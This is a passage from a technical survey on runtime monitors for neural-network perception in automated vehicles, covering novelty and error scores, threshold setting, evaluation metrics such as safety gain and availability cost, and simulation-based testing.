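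A classifier's softmax values must add up to 1 even when no class fits. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel had described this overconfidence in 2017, and their softmax score is still the baseline in most comparisons.

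A later method, ODIN, divides every zᵢ by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 3, the confidence of 0.94 falls to 0.61. The top class stays the same, but fewer inputs have a confidence near 1, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs are easier to separate. In the clothing test, T = 3 and a confidence cut-off of 0.6 removed many clothing images without harming performance on digits. ODIN also changes each input slightly to raise the top confidence, which usually rises more for familiar inputs. This step requires a calculation backwards through the network and a second forward run.

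Another variant replaces the maximum with the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the network spreads its confidence over many classes. It has the same weakness, because the entropy is low when the network is confidently wrong.

### Reconstruction error

For a monitor based on an autoencoder, the usual score is the mean squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂, taken over all n pixels:

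s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The main cost is running a second network alongside the detector for every image. SMIRK's safety cage uses this method.

Averaging the reconstruction error over a whole image can hide a large error on the object that matters. SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels, and a pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels covers about 1.1 percent of them. Even if the autoencoder's error is ten times higher inside that box than elsewhere, the average rises by only 10 percent. A change in background from open field to dense hedge could easily raise it more. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring the error only inside a detected box.

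Hendrycks and Gimpel fed reconstruction error, together with the network's features and softmax values, into another network trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. This combines several sources of evidence, but developers have to collect unfamiliar examples first, and the trained network may not recognise kinds of unfamiliar images missing from those examples.

### Distance in feature space

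An input's activations in a late layer of a network form a list of numbers called a feature vector. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so a monitor can measure how far a new input's vector is from the vectors of the training data. For a single neuron, the simplest measure is the z-score, (v − μ)/σ, where v is the neuron's value for the new input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its values on the training data. If the neuron's values follow a bell curve, about 99.7 percent of them have a z-score between −3 and 3.

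Checking neurons one by one overlooks how they vary together. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The values (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the z-score check, although (2, −2) breaks the pattern. The Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, takes the correlation into account:

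s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here, z is the new feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The developers calculate μ_c and Σ once, from the training data. In the car, the monitor calculates the squared distance to each class average and uses the smallest as the score. In the example, (2, 2) scores about 4 and (2, −2) scores 80.

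With 2,048 features, Σ⁻¹ has about 4.2 million entries. Multiplying by it for every object and class adds computation, but a large detector already performs billions of operations per image.

The usual thresholds for this distance assume that the data are normally distributed, but real features may not be. Cheng and colleagues suggest Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious alternative for single neurons. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it guarantees only that at least 89 percent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a developer who wants few false alarms has to allow a much wider range of values.

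The choice of layer can matter even more. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared layers of a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The same distance calculation reached 86.6 percent on the last hidden layer and 96.3 percent on the last general image-processing layer. Their explanation is that layers built only to separate the known classes need not preserve what makes an unknown object different.

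A nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance from a new feature vector to the k closest ones stored from training, without assuming that the training features follow a particular distribution. The car has to store many training features and search them for every object.

### Activation ranges and patterns

A range monitor records the lowest and highest value that each neuron took on the training data. The score for a new input is the number of neurons whose values fall outside their recorded ranges. The strictest version raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.

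A pattern monitor writes 1 for each neuron whose value exceeds a constant cⱼ and 0 for the others. Its score is the number of digits in which the new pattern differs from the closest pattern recorded in training. Both monitors need little computation. The range monitor makes two comparisons per neuron, and the pattern monitor uses a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram to look up a pattern in time proportional to the number of neurons.

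In a small example, two neurons give the values (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 5) for three training images. The range monitor stores 1 to 4 for the first neuron and 2 to 5 for the second. The pattern monitor compares the two values with constants, here 2.2 and 3.6, and records 0 for a value below its constant and 1 for a value above it. It stores 00 from the first two images and 11 from the third. The range monitor accepts a new image with the values (4, 2) because each value is in range, although no training image combined a high first value with a low second one. The pattern monitor rejects the image because the pattern 10 is not stored.

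The opposite happens with an image with the values (4.3, 5.1), which the range monitor rejects although it is close to the third training image. Small changes in light can cause alarms like this. Cheng (2020) had trouble with them when he tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, as described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*. For each training image, his robust version calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could reach if every input value changed by up to Δ. It does this by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the layers of the network. The monitor then stores these wider ranges, or all the patterns they allow.

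Suppose such a change can move each neuron's value in the example by at most 0.5. The ranges widen to 0.5–4.5 and 1.5–5.5. For the second training image, the first neuron's value can now be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, on either side of its constant, so the pattern monitor must also store the pattern 10.

| New values | Range | Robust range | Pattern | Robust pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
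| (4.3, 5.1) | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| (4, 2) | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| (5, 3) | reject | reject | reject | accept |

The robust range monitor removes a false alarm, but the robust pattern monitor no longer rejects anything in the table, including the unfamiliar combination (4, 2). With only two neurons, accepting one extra pattern weakens the monitor far more than it would in a real network, but the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting unfamiliar input is the same.

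Cheng proved that the robust version of the monitor will not raise an alarm if an input differs from some training input by at most Δ in every value. Developers can apply Δ to the pixels or to the values of any layer before the monitored one.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so it does not ensure that the monitor rejects unfamiliar input. It also does not ensure that the network's answer is right, even on input very close to a training image. It covers little of the ordinary variation in traffic, because moving a pedestrian slightly to the left changes many pixels by far more than a small Δ.

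On the race track, the network steered by predicting waypoints from camera images. The robust version of the monitor cut false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent of images, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. At ten images per second, false alarms would fall from about 223 an hour to 45. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

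Other researchers have made the stored region fit the data more closely. One method groups the training points into clusters and records a separate range for each, so the empty space between clusters no longer counts as familiar. Another allows up to a fixed number of neurons to fall outside their ranges.

### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can also train several networks for the same task and measure how much their answers differ. If network m gives a pedestrian confidence pₘ, and p̄ is the average over M networks, the score can be the variance:

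s(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

Five networks that give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.052. If all five give 0.6, the average is the same but the variance is 0. The variance therefore adds information that a single confidence value lacks.

Five networks need roughly five times the computation of one. If a single run takes 30 milliseconds, five in a row take 150, which is too slow for ten images per second. Running one network several times with a different random selection of neurons switched off, a technique called dropout, uses less memory but doesn't save time. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, suggests that this could replace fault injection, the ISO 26262 method of deliberately corrupting values to see how software copes. Corrupting one of several million parameters reveals little about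 a network, whereas switching off parts of it shows how much its answer depends on them.

Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes. If none of the training images showed a person in a wheelchair, all five networks might confidently detect no one, and the variance would be close to 0. Object detectors are harder to monitor this way because the monitor first has to match the boxes from different networks that belong to the same object.

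### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold from validation data, which are images from inside the ODD that they did not use for training. They score each image or object and often choose the value that 95 percent of the scores stay below. The remaining 5 percent are false alarms. This rate is convenient for comparing methods, but at ten images per second it means 1,800 false alarms an hour.

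Lee and colleagues treat the decision as a statistical test. If k of the n validation scores are at least as high as the new one, they calculate

u = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

and reject the object when u is at most a chosen limit α. With 999 validation scores, of which 19 are at least as high, u is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A monitor with α = 0.05 rejects the object. The chance of rejecting a familiar object is then at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

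The proof requires the new object and the validation objects to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Driving data often violate this condition. A validation set recorded in summer is not exchangeable with objects seen in winter, and a thousand consecutive images from one street contain much less information than a thousand from different streets. The number of validation scores also limits how rare false alarms can provably be. Since u is never below 1/(n + 1), limiting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 scores.

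This procedure needs no unfamiliar examples, which helps because developers can't collect everything that might appear on a road. They do need some to test how much unfamiliar input the monitor detects. A threshold tuned on one kind of novelty may fail on another, and Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for using clothing as the only unfamiliar input.

Henriksson recommends choosing the threshold by the network's error rate on the inputs the monitor accepts. Developers plot the share of inputs accepted against this error rate. Suppose a network is wrong on 4 percent of all images, but on only 1 percent of the nine-tenths with the lowest scores. If the safety requirement allows a 1 percent error rate, the monitor can accept those images and reject the remaining tenth. A safety engineer can use these figures directly, which is harder with a threshold chosen to keep 95 percent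 of familiar input.

### Why detectors are harder to monitor than classifiers

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so its monitor needs only one score. A detector gives an answer for each object, and a single score for the whole image would mix a pedestrian with the road, the sky and the parked cars. Since the background usually fills most of the image, the monitor may reject an image because of unusual clouds, or accept one with an unknown animal because everything around the animal is familiar.

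Scoring each box separately removes much of the background but makes a false alarm more likely in each image. If the monitor wrongly rejects 5 percent of familiar objects and an image contains ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

Boxes also differ in ways unrelated to novelty. When Lee and colleagues set one threshold on BDD100K to reject 5 percent of familiar objects, the actual false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 36.6 percent, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. This is a serious problem in a car, because distant pedestrians appear in small boxes and people stepping off a kerb often enter at the edge. Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, uses the Mahalanobis distance but compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size and the same contact with the edge, which narrowed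 the range to between 2.6 and 5.8 percent. Grouping by size alone still left some boxes with a false alarm rate above 36 percent.

The area around the box still affects the score, because each feature draws on some pixels outside it. Lee and colleagues checked this by scoring boxes that contained no object. In one test on everyday photographs, PLUM separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 73.5 percent on these empty boxes, so part of its success in that test came from the look of the photographs. On BDD100K, the AUROC stayed within 6 points of the 50 percent expected from guessing.

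The hardest case is an object for which the detector draws no box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) ran a detector trained on BDD100K on a standard collection of images with unknown objects. The detector drew no box in 59 percent of the images in one part of the collection, and the usual evaluation leaves such images out. Across several detectors, monitors correctly identified about 14 percent of unknown objects that resembled a known class, and between 3 and 9 percent of those least like the training data. The detectors found objects that resembled a known class more easily, but also mistook them for known objects more often.

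### Results on driving data

The newest scores separate known from unknown objects much better than softmax confidence does. Lee and colleagues compared the scores on a detector trained on BDD100K, using unknown objects from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The right-hand column shows the share of unknown objects that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known ones, so lower is better.

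| Method | AUROC (%) | Unknown objects accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, standard version | 88.1 | 57.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.1 | 42.5 |
| SAFE, a small network trained on the detector's layers | 92.0 | 23.9 |
| PLUM | 95.1 | 24.4 |

Large vision models pretrained on huge, varied image collections do better still. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses one, SAM 3, which finds objects that match a written description. If the detector reports a car, the monitor gives SAM 3 the word "car" and accepts the detection only if SAM 3 finds a car in roughly the same place. On BDD100K, this method reached an AUROC of 98.5 percent and accepted 4.6 percent of unknown objects from MS-COCO. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the test used a different detector and only the first 200 BDD100K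 images.

SAM 3 took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre chip, which is all the time available at ten images per second. In a test on everyday photographs, the monitor wrongly accepted 4 percent of large unknown objects and 22 percent of small ones. The monitor cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed, because it checks only the objects the detector has reported.

All these BDD100K results probably overstate how well the monitors work. The unknown objects come from separate photographs of things such as zebras and pizzas, taken with other cameras in other places. These photographs are supposed to contain no known objects, but Montoya and colleagues found people, a known class, in some of them. *ALOOD* (2026) uses a more realistic test for lidar. It treats nine classes in the driving dataset nuScenes as unknown and trains only on scenes without them, so known and unknown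 objects come from the same sensor.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested whole-image monitors on objects that actually lay on roads. They took Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, as familiar and Lost and Found, which shows road hazards in similar surroundings, as unfamiliar. Their best monitor took its features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained model, and estimated how common such features were in the training images. It did this with a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible function g to reshape the cloud of training features f into a standard bell curve. With N for the height of that bell curve and J for the matrix of derivatives of g, the score is

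s(x) = −log [ N(g(f)) · |det J(f)| ]

This monitor reached an AUROC of 95 percent and accepted 16 percent of the images with hazards. Scores based on the driving network's own outputs reached only 50 to 60 percent. A far simpler monitor compares features from another pretrained model, CLIP, with the average of the training features. It reached 93 percent but accepted 27 percent of the hazard images. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the pretrained features. For a carmaker with limited computing power, the simpler monitor may be the better choice.

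Results for weather were less consistent. The Grounding DINO monitor flagged all the images with dense artificial fog or artificial raindrops on the lens, but accepted 36 percent of those with light artificial fog and 35 percent of those with real rain. Testing only with artificial weather would have made the monitor look more reliable than it is.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that common driving benchmarks for monitors that mark individual pixels score only the road region, so they don't count false alarms elsewhere in the image, such as those triggered by a balcony or a tree. A car that processes the full image would still have to deal with those alarms.

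### From novelty to missed objects

Keser and colleagues also tested whether networks made more mistakes on unfamiliar images. They had networks trained on Cityscapes label every pixel in images of Indian streets, and measured accuracy by the IoU of predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. One network scored 43.6 percent on all the images and 49.4 percent on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The familiarity score was therefore related to errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised accuracy by only about 6 points.

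Predicting missed objects directly is even harder. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes and trained it on examples of the detector's failures. An image counted as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. The monitor calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles for each channel in two of the detector's internal layers. A small network processes these values over four lidar images spanning 1.5 seconds.

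The monitor reached an AUROC of 70.4 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for a version that used one image at a time. A nearest-neighbour novelty score reached 61.7 percent. The detector's own confidence reached only 43.6 percent, which is worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and more that the detector finds with high confidence.

The detector missed an object in 918 of the 6,019 test images, or about 15 percent. To catch 95 percent of these errors, the monitor also had to raise an alarm on 76 percent of the images without errors. At that setting, it would raise about 4,740 alarms, of which about 870, or 18 percent, would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a missed object only from 15 to 18 percent, which could not justify braking. A stricter threshold raises it to about 27 percent, but the monitor then misses half the errors. Yatbaz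 and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism that could work alone.

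## How to tell whether a monitor makes the car safer

Researchers usually report how well a monitor separates two groups of test images, but a carmaker needs to know how many dangerous errors the monitor would stop on the road and how many needless reactions it would cause. Both numbers depend on the monitor, how often the network is wrong, and what the car does after an alarm.

### What the standard scores leave out

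A monitor's detection rate, or recall, is the share of the network's errors on which it raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which it raises an alarm. A stricter threshold increases both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The AUROC is the area under this curve, so it also covers thresholds no carmaker would choose. Another common measure is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of errors. For the lidar monitor TRIM, this was 76 percent.

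The value of an alarm depends on how often the network is wrong, although neither measure does. Suppose a car processes 1,000,000 frames (single camera images) and the network is wrong on 0.5 percent of them. The monitor catches 80 percent of the errors and falsely rejects 2 percent of the correct frames.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Network right | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
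| Total | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 23,900 alarms, about one in six, are justified. At ten frames per second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, so the car would have roughly 700 false alarms an hour.

This monitor scores well on standard measures, but most of its alarms on the road would be false. A ROC curve of the usual shape through this one point has an area of at least 0.89, and on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, 98 percent of the alarms would be justified. On the road, however, there are 199 correct frames for every wrong one, so a false alarm rate of 2 percent produces about four false alarms for every error. The rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent before half the alarms were justified.

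A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the AUROC when one group is much larger than the other. But precision changes with the mix of images in the test set, so developers have to recalculate it for the error rate they expect on the road.

### A common test for monitors

In 2019, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues found no established way to compare monitors, because most researchers tested their own with data and measures they had chosen themselves. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* proposed a framework with four combinations of datasets, six test cases and seven measures. Each test case pairs familiar images with unfamiliar ones. One pairs handwritten digits with characters from other alphabets, and another pairs small photographs with photographs from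 a different collection. Two pair simulated sunny highways with fog or city streets, and two pair real daytime driving in dry weather with night or rain.

The researchers tried two monitors on three of the six cases. One used softmax confidence and the other an autoencoder.

| Measure | Softmax, small photographs | Autoencoder, fog | Autoencoder, city |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
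| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 0.284 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 95% detection | 0.623 | 1 | 1 |
| Novel images missed at 95% false alarms | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of images accepted when the original accuracy returns | 0.226 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Share of images accepted when no novel image gets through | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

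The softmax monitor had an AUROC of 0.857, but at a 5 percent false alarm rate it caught only 28 percent of the novel images. The network was 91.9 percent accurate on familiar photographs, and to match that accuracy on the mixed set, the monitor had to reject more than three-quarters of the images. Some errors had the lowest scores, so no threshold could remove them all. The test was somewhat unfair to the network, because the familiar and novel collections both contain animals and vehicles, yet the researchers counted every answer on the novel images as wrong.

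The autoencoder separated the simulated scenes perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1, although the city scenes scored much closer to the highway scenes than the foggy scenes did. The 0.5 and 0.62 in the last row are the proportions of highway images in the two test sets. The researchers had not connected a perception network to this monitor, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would have prevented any errors. The paper set up a comparison of the two monitors but had not yet run them on the same case.

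Henriksson describes the follow-up, which compared three monitoring methods on four networks at every tenth pass through the training data. As a network became more accurate, the monitors got better at telling familiar images from novel ones. Once it began to overfit, memorising its training images, the monitors quickly got worse, until they could not tell ordinary images from random noise. A carmaker that retrains its network therefore has to test the monitor again.

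The follow-up also corrected one of the seven measures. The earlier version required each network to regain its own original accuracy, which penalised good networks because they had a higher accuracy to regain and so had to reject more images. The later version uses the same target for all networks.

### Turning risk and coverage into a requirement

The last two rows of the table come from a risk-coverage curve, which Henriksson recommends for choosing a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. In the million-frame example, the network alone has 100 percent coverage and 0.5 percent risk. With the monitor, the car uses 976,100 frames, of which 1,000 are wrong, so coverage falls to 97.6 percent and risk to 0.1 percent.

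A safety engineer can write a requirement such as a risk of at most 0.2 percent at a coverage of at least 95 percent. The hazard analysis sets the risk limit. The coverage minimum keeps developers from meeting that limit with a monitor that rejects nearly every input.

Henriksson gives the example of a network that labels every pixel in a street scene, with risk defined as 1 − IoU. One requirement is an IoU of 95 percent for objects within 80 metres, and another is at least 50 percent coverage inside the ODD. The network alone fails the first. If the monitor rejects enough pixels to bring the risk down to 0.05, coverage is 62 percent and the system meets both. No monitor threshold achieves an IoU of 98 percent. If the hazard analysis shows that 98 percent is necessary, the engineers have to revise the requirement, train the network further or narrow the ODD.

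This curve probably overstates the network's performance, because Henriksson drew it from training images. Coverage is also an average over pixels. Rejecting 38 percent of them could do little harm or a great deal, depending on whether they show the sky or the person ahead.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Risk and coverage describe the network and its monitor, but not what happens to the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that can include the consequences. Let S be a score for how safely things turn out after a prediction, and M a score for how well the car gets on with its trip. Averaged over all inputs,

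safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect network) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

In the simplest version, S is 0 when the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 when the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The million-frame example then has a safety gain of 4,000/1,000,000, or 0.004, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0199. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.005, the network's error rate without a monitor.

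This version treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 sign as 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. It also treats false alarms as a mere inconvenience, which is wrong for a car that brakes hard after each one. Suppose each caught error prevents an average harm H, and each false alarm causes an average harm h. The monitor in the example makes the car safer only if

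4,000 × H > 19,900 × h

so h has to be less than about a fifth of H. If the fallback is to ease off the accelerator, that condition is easy to meet. With full braking in dense highway traffic it may not be, especially as many of the caught errors would have done no harm anyway. The same monitor can therefore make one car safer and another more dangerous.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar effect in a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. Its monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when they judged it on each candidate site separately, but 0.108 when they judged it on where the drone would finally land. The residual hazard rose from 0.195 to 0.212. Rejecting a good site can leave only worse ones, and in some cases the monitor made the outcome less safe.

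### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) input, but Ferreira and colleagues prefer to count the wrong predictions that monitors catch. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in full for making wrong predictions the target, which they call out-of-model-scope detection.

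They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where out-of-distribution (OOD) data begins. They brightened a set of photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. If the first step already counts as OOD, a monitor that rejects every image at that step discards about four correct answers for each error it catches.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, simulated using the known labels of 27 test sets and two networks, missed some of the networks' errors. When the novel images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most tests. It missed more when the novel images were altered or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

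The gap can be much wider on the road, where familiar input is far more common than in these test sets. Suppose 10,000 of the million frames are novel, and the network gets 2,000 of them wrong, along with 3,000 of the 990,000 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1, catches the 2,000 errors on novel frames but misses the other 3,000 and rejects 8,000 correct frames. Its safety gain is 0.002, half that of the imperfect monitor in the original example.

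Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to detect novelty. A range monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but didn't stand out at detecting novelty. When they left out training images that the network got wrong, it caught 77 percent of errors instead of 75, with precision unchanged at 68 percent. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also evaluates monitors on errors, for similar reasons. Guérin and colleagues used only small benchmark images, so the percentages may not carry over to driving, but the distinction between catching errors and detecting novelty does.

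A novelty alarm can still be a good reason to slow down when the network happens to be right, because it is a sign that the test results may no longer apply. In safety engineering, as Hodge and colleagues note, any safety claim applies only within the stated operating conditions, so the car has to recognise when it has left them. In the last example, the network was wrong on one novel frame in five, but its developers would not have known this in advance because their tests did not include novel frames. Such frames are also missing from the data used to tune a monitor to catch known errors.

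Several of the critics now use both novelty monitors and error monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested both on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The novelty monitor checked brightness, saturation and two other image properties. The error monitor checked the network's internal values against ranges recorded from correct detections. A third monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were inside the ODD.

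| Images | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Ordinary | novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary | error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Ordinary | all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| Medium fog | novelty | 0.199 | 0.062 | 0.587 |
| Medium fog | error | 0.057 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| Heavy noise | novelty | 0.816 | 0 | 0.184 |
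| Heavy noise | error | 0.047 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

On ordinary images, the error monitor caught about as many errors as the novelty monitor while rejecting less than half as many correct results. In heavy noise it was nearly useless, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on. The novelty monitor rejected every noisy image, which is reasonable when the network is wrong on 82 percent of them. But in medium fog, it rejected three correct results for each error it caught.

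Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors on ordinary images and needlessly rejected 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that rate of needless rejections too high for a safety-critical system. Their results support using errors to measure how much safer a monitor makes the system, while keeping a novelty monitor for when the error monitor stops working.

### Errors that last longer than one frame

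All the rates so far treat frames as separate events, so they don't show whether errors occur in a row. If the 1,000 errors left over in the million-frame example are isolated, the car loses only a tenth of a second to each. But the same number of errors could come from missing ten pedestrians for ten seconds (100 consecutive frames) each, which is long enough for the car to hit all of them.

The detection rate can mislead in the same way. A monitor that catches 80 percent of wrong frames will miss an error lasting five frames only about three times in 10,000, provided its decisions on different frames are independent. If it reacts the same way to all five because they look nearly identical, it will miss one such error in five.

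Requirements can cover sequences of frames. One of Henriksson's examples requires that in 99 percent of ten-frame sequences, the IoU falls below 80 percent in no more than two frames. Henriksson could not check this because the labelled images in the dataset were too far apart in time. The thesis leaves out time series for lack of suitable public data.

A simulator can supply continuous sequences and show whether an error leads to an accident. Guerin and colleagues used one to test a car with a YOLO detector and automatic braking in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the image contrast and looks for bounding boxes that appear suddenly, and any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels.

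| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside when measured by frames, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80 percent of its driving time. A single false alarm ended a run, so a car that could set off again would lose less driving time. But the simulated car stopped instantly, which a real one can't do, so the monitor may prevent fewer accidents in a real car than it did in the test.

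### Tests against collisions in 2026

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) scored monitors by whether they gave warning in the three seconds before a collision. They set each monitor's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5 percent per frame. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator with Apollo's own perception switched on. The two tests involved cars cutting in on a highway and cars crossing at an intersection.

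At the intersection, an autoencoder monitor called SelfOracle had an AUROC of 90.3 percent, but it detected only 52.5 percent of the dangerous frames, and half its alarms were false. On the highway, where dangerous frames were rarer, only 16 percent of its alarms were justified. Even that figure is optimistic, because a quarter of the highway runs ended in a collision, far more than in ordinary driving. The researchers' own monitor, which combines signals from perception, prediction, planning and control, detected 76.3 percent of dangerous frames at the intersection and 47 percent on the highway. They trained it on collisions from the same two situations, an advantage it would lose in an unfamiliar kind of accident.

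Counting every collision that had at least one warning before it can make a monitor look better than it is. SelfOracle warned before 97.3 percent of the highway collisions, but each collision had about 59 dangerous frames before it, so a monitor that raised alarms at random on 5 percent of frames would have warned before about 95 percent of the collisions. Requiring ten warnings in a row, which took about half a second, makes false alarms tolerable, but it reduced SelfOracle's figure to 12 percent and that of the researchers' own monitor from 81.3 to 34.7 percent.

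Some recent work has not reached this stage. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors, one that compares different perception models and one that detects unfamiliar scenes. Its developers have so far checked each monitor separately and have not measured rates. They plan quantitative tests on public roads.

A newer kind of driving network outputs a written explanation along with the planned path, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 such pairs from Nvidia's open model Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the images did not support what the explanations described. In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path contradicted the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

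Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but like novelty, it is only a proxy for danger. Even a perfect check for disagreement would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 19 of the 91 safe ones. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. The researchers had also removed the unreliable explanations by hand before looking for disagreement, which nobody could do in a moving car.

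## How simulated test cases are built and chosen

A simulated test case runs driving software in one fully specified traffic situation and ends with a pass or a fail. The value of the result depends on how the simulator and the software interact, which situations the engineers choose and what they count as a failure.

### One run, step by step

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, connected a commercial vehicle simulator, CarMaker, to the Apollo driving software. A run on their platform starts with a scenario file in a standard format called OpenSCENARIO. It sets where the other road users start, how fast they move and when they change speed or direction. A separate map file describes the road. CarMaker loads both files, sends Apollo a start point, a destination and a desired speed, and starts Apollo's modules.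 The two programs then repeat the same loop at short intervals:

1. CarMaker sends Apollo the car's position, speed and heading, together with the sensor data.
2. Apollo plans a path and sends back steering, accelerator and brake commands.
3. CarMaker calculates how the car responds, moves the other road users and produces new sensor data.

Both programs log the run. Engineers use the logs to calculate measures such as the smallest distance to another road user or the lowest time to collision (TTC). A verdict rule then uses these measures to determine whether the run passes or fails.

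The sensor data can be simple or detailed. Bi and colleagues gave Apollo an exact list of the surrounding objects, with their type, size, position and speed. Their runs therefore tested planning and control, but not whether a network would recognise the objects. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) also simulated lidar data, so the driving software had to find a crossing pedestrian itself. With this extra detail, a run took about 30 seconds on average.

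### Stored images and the closed loop

Testing a network on stored images takes much less work, because a program only has to compare the network's answer for each image with the correct one, and no real or simulated car has to drive. The drawback is that the network's answers don't affect the images that follow.

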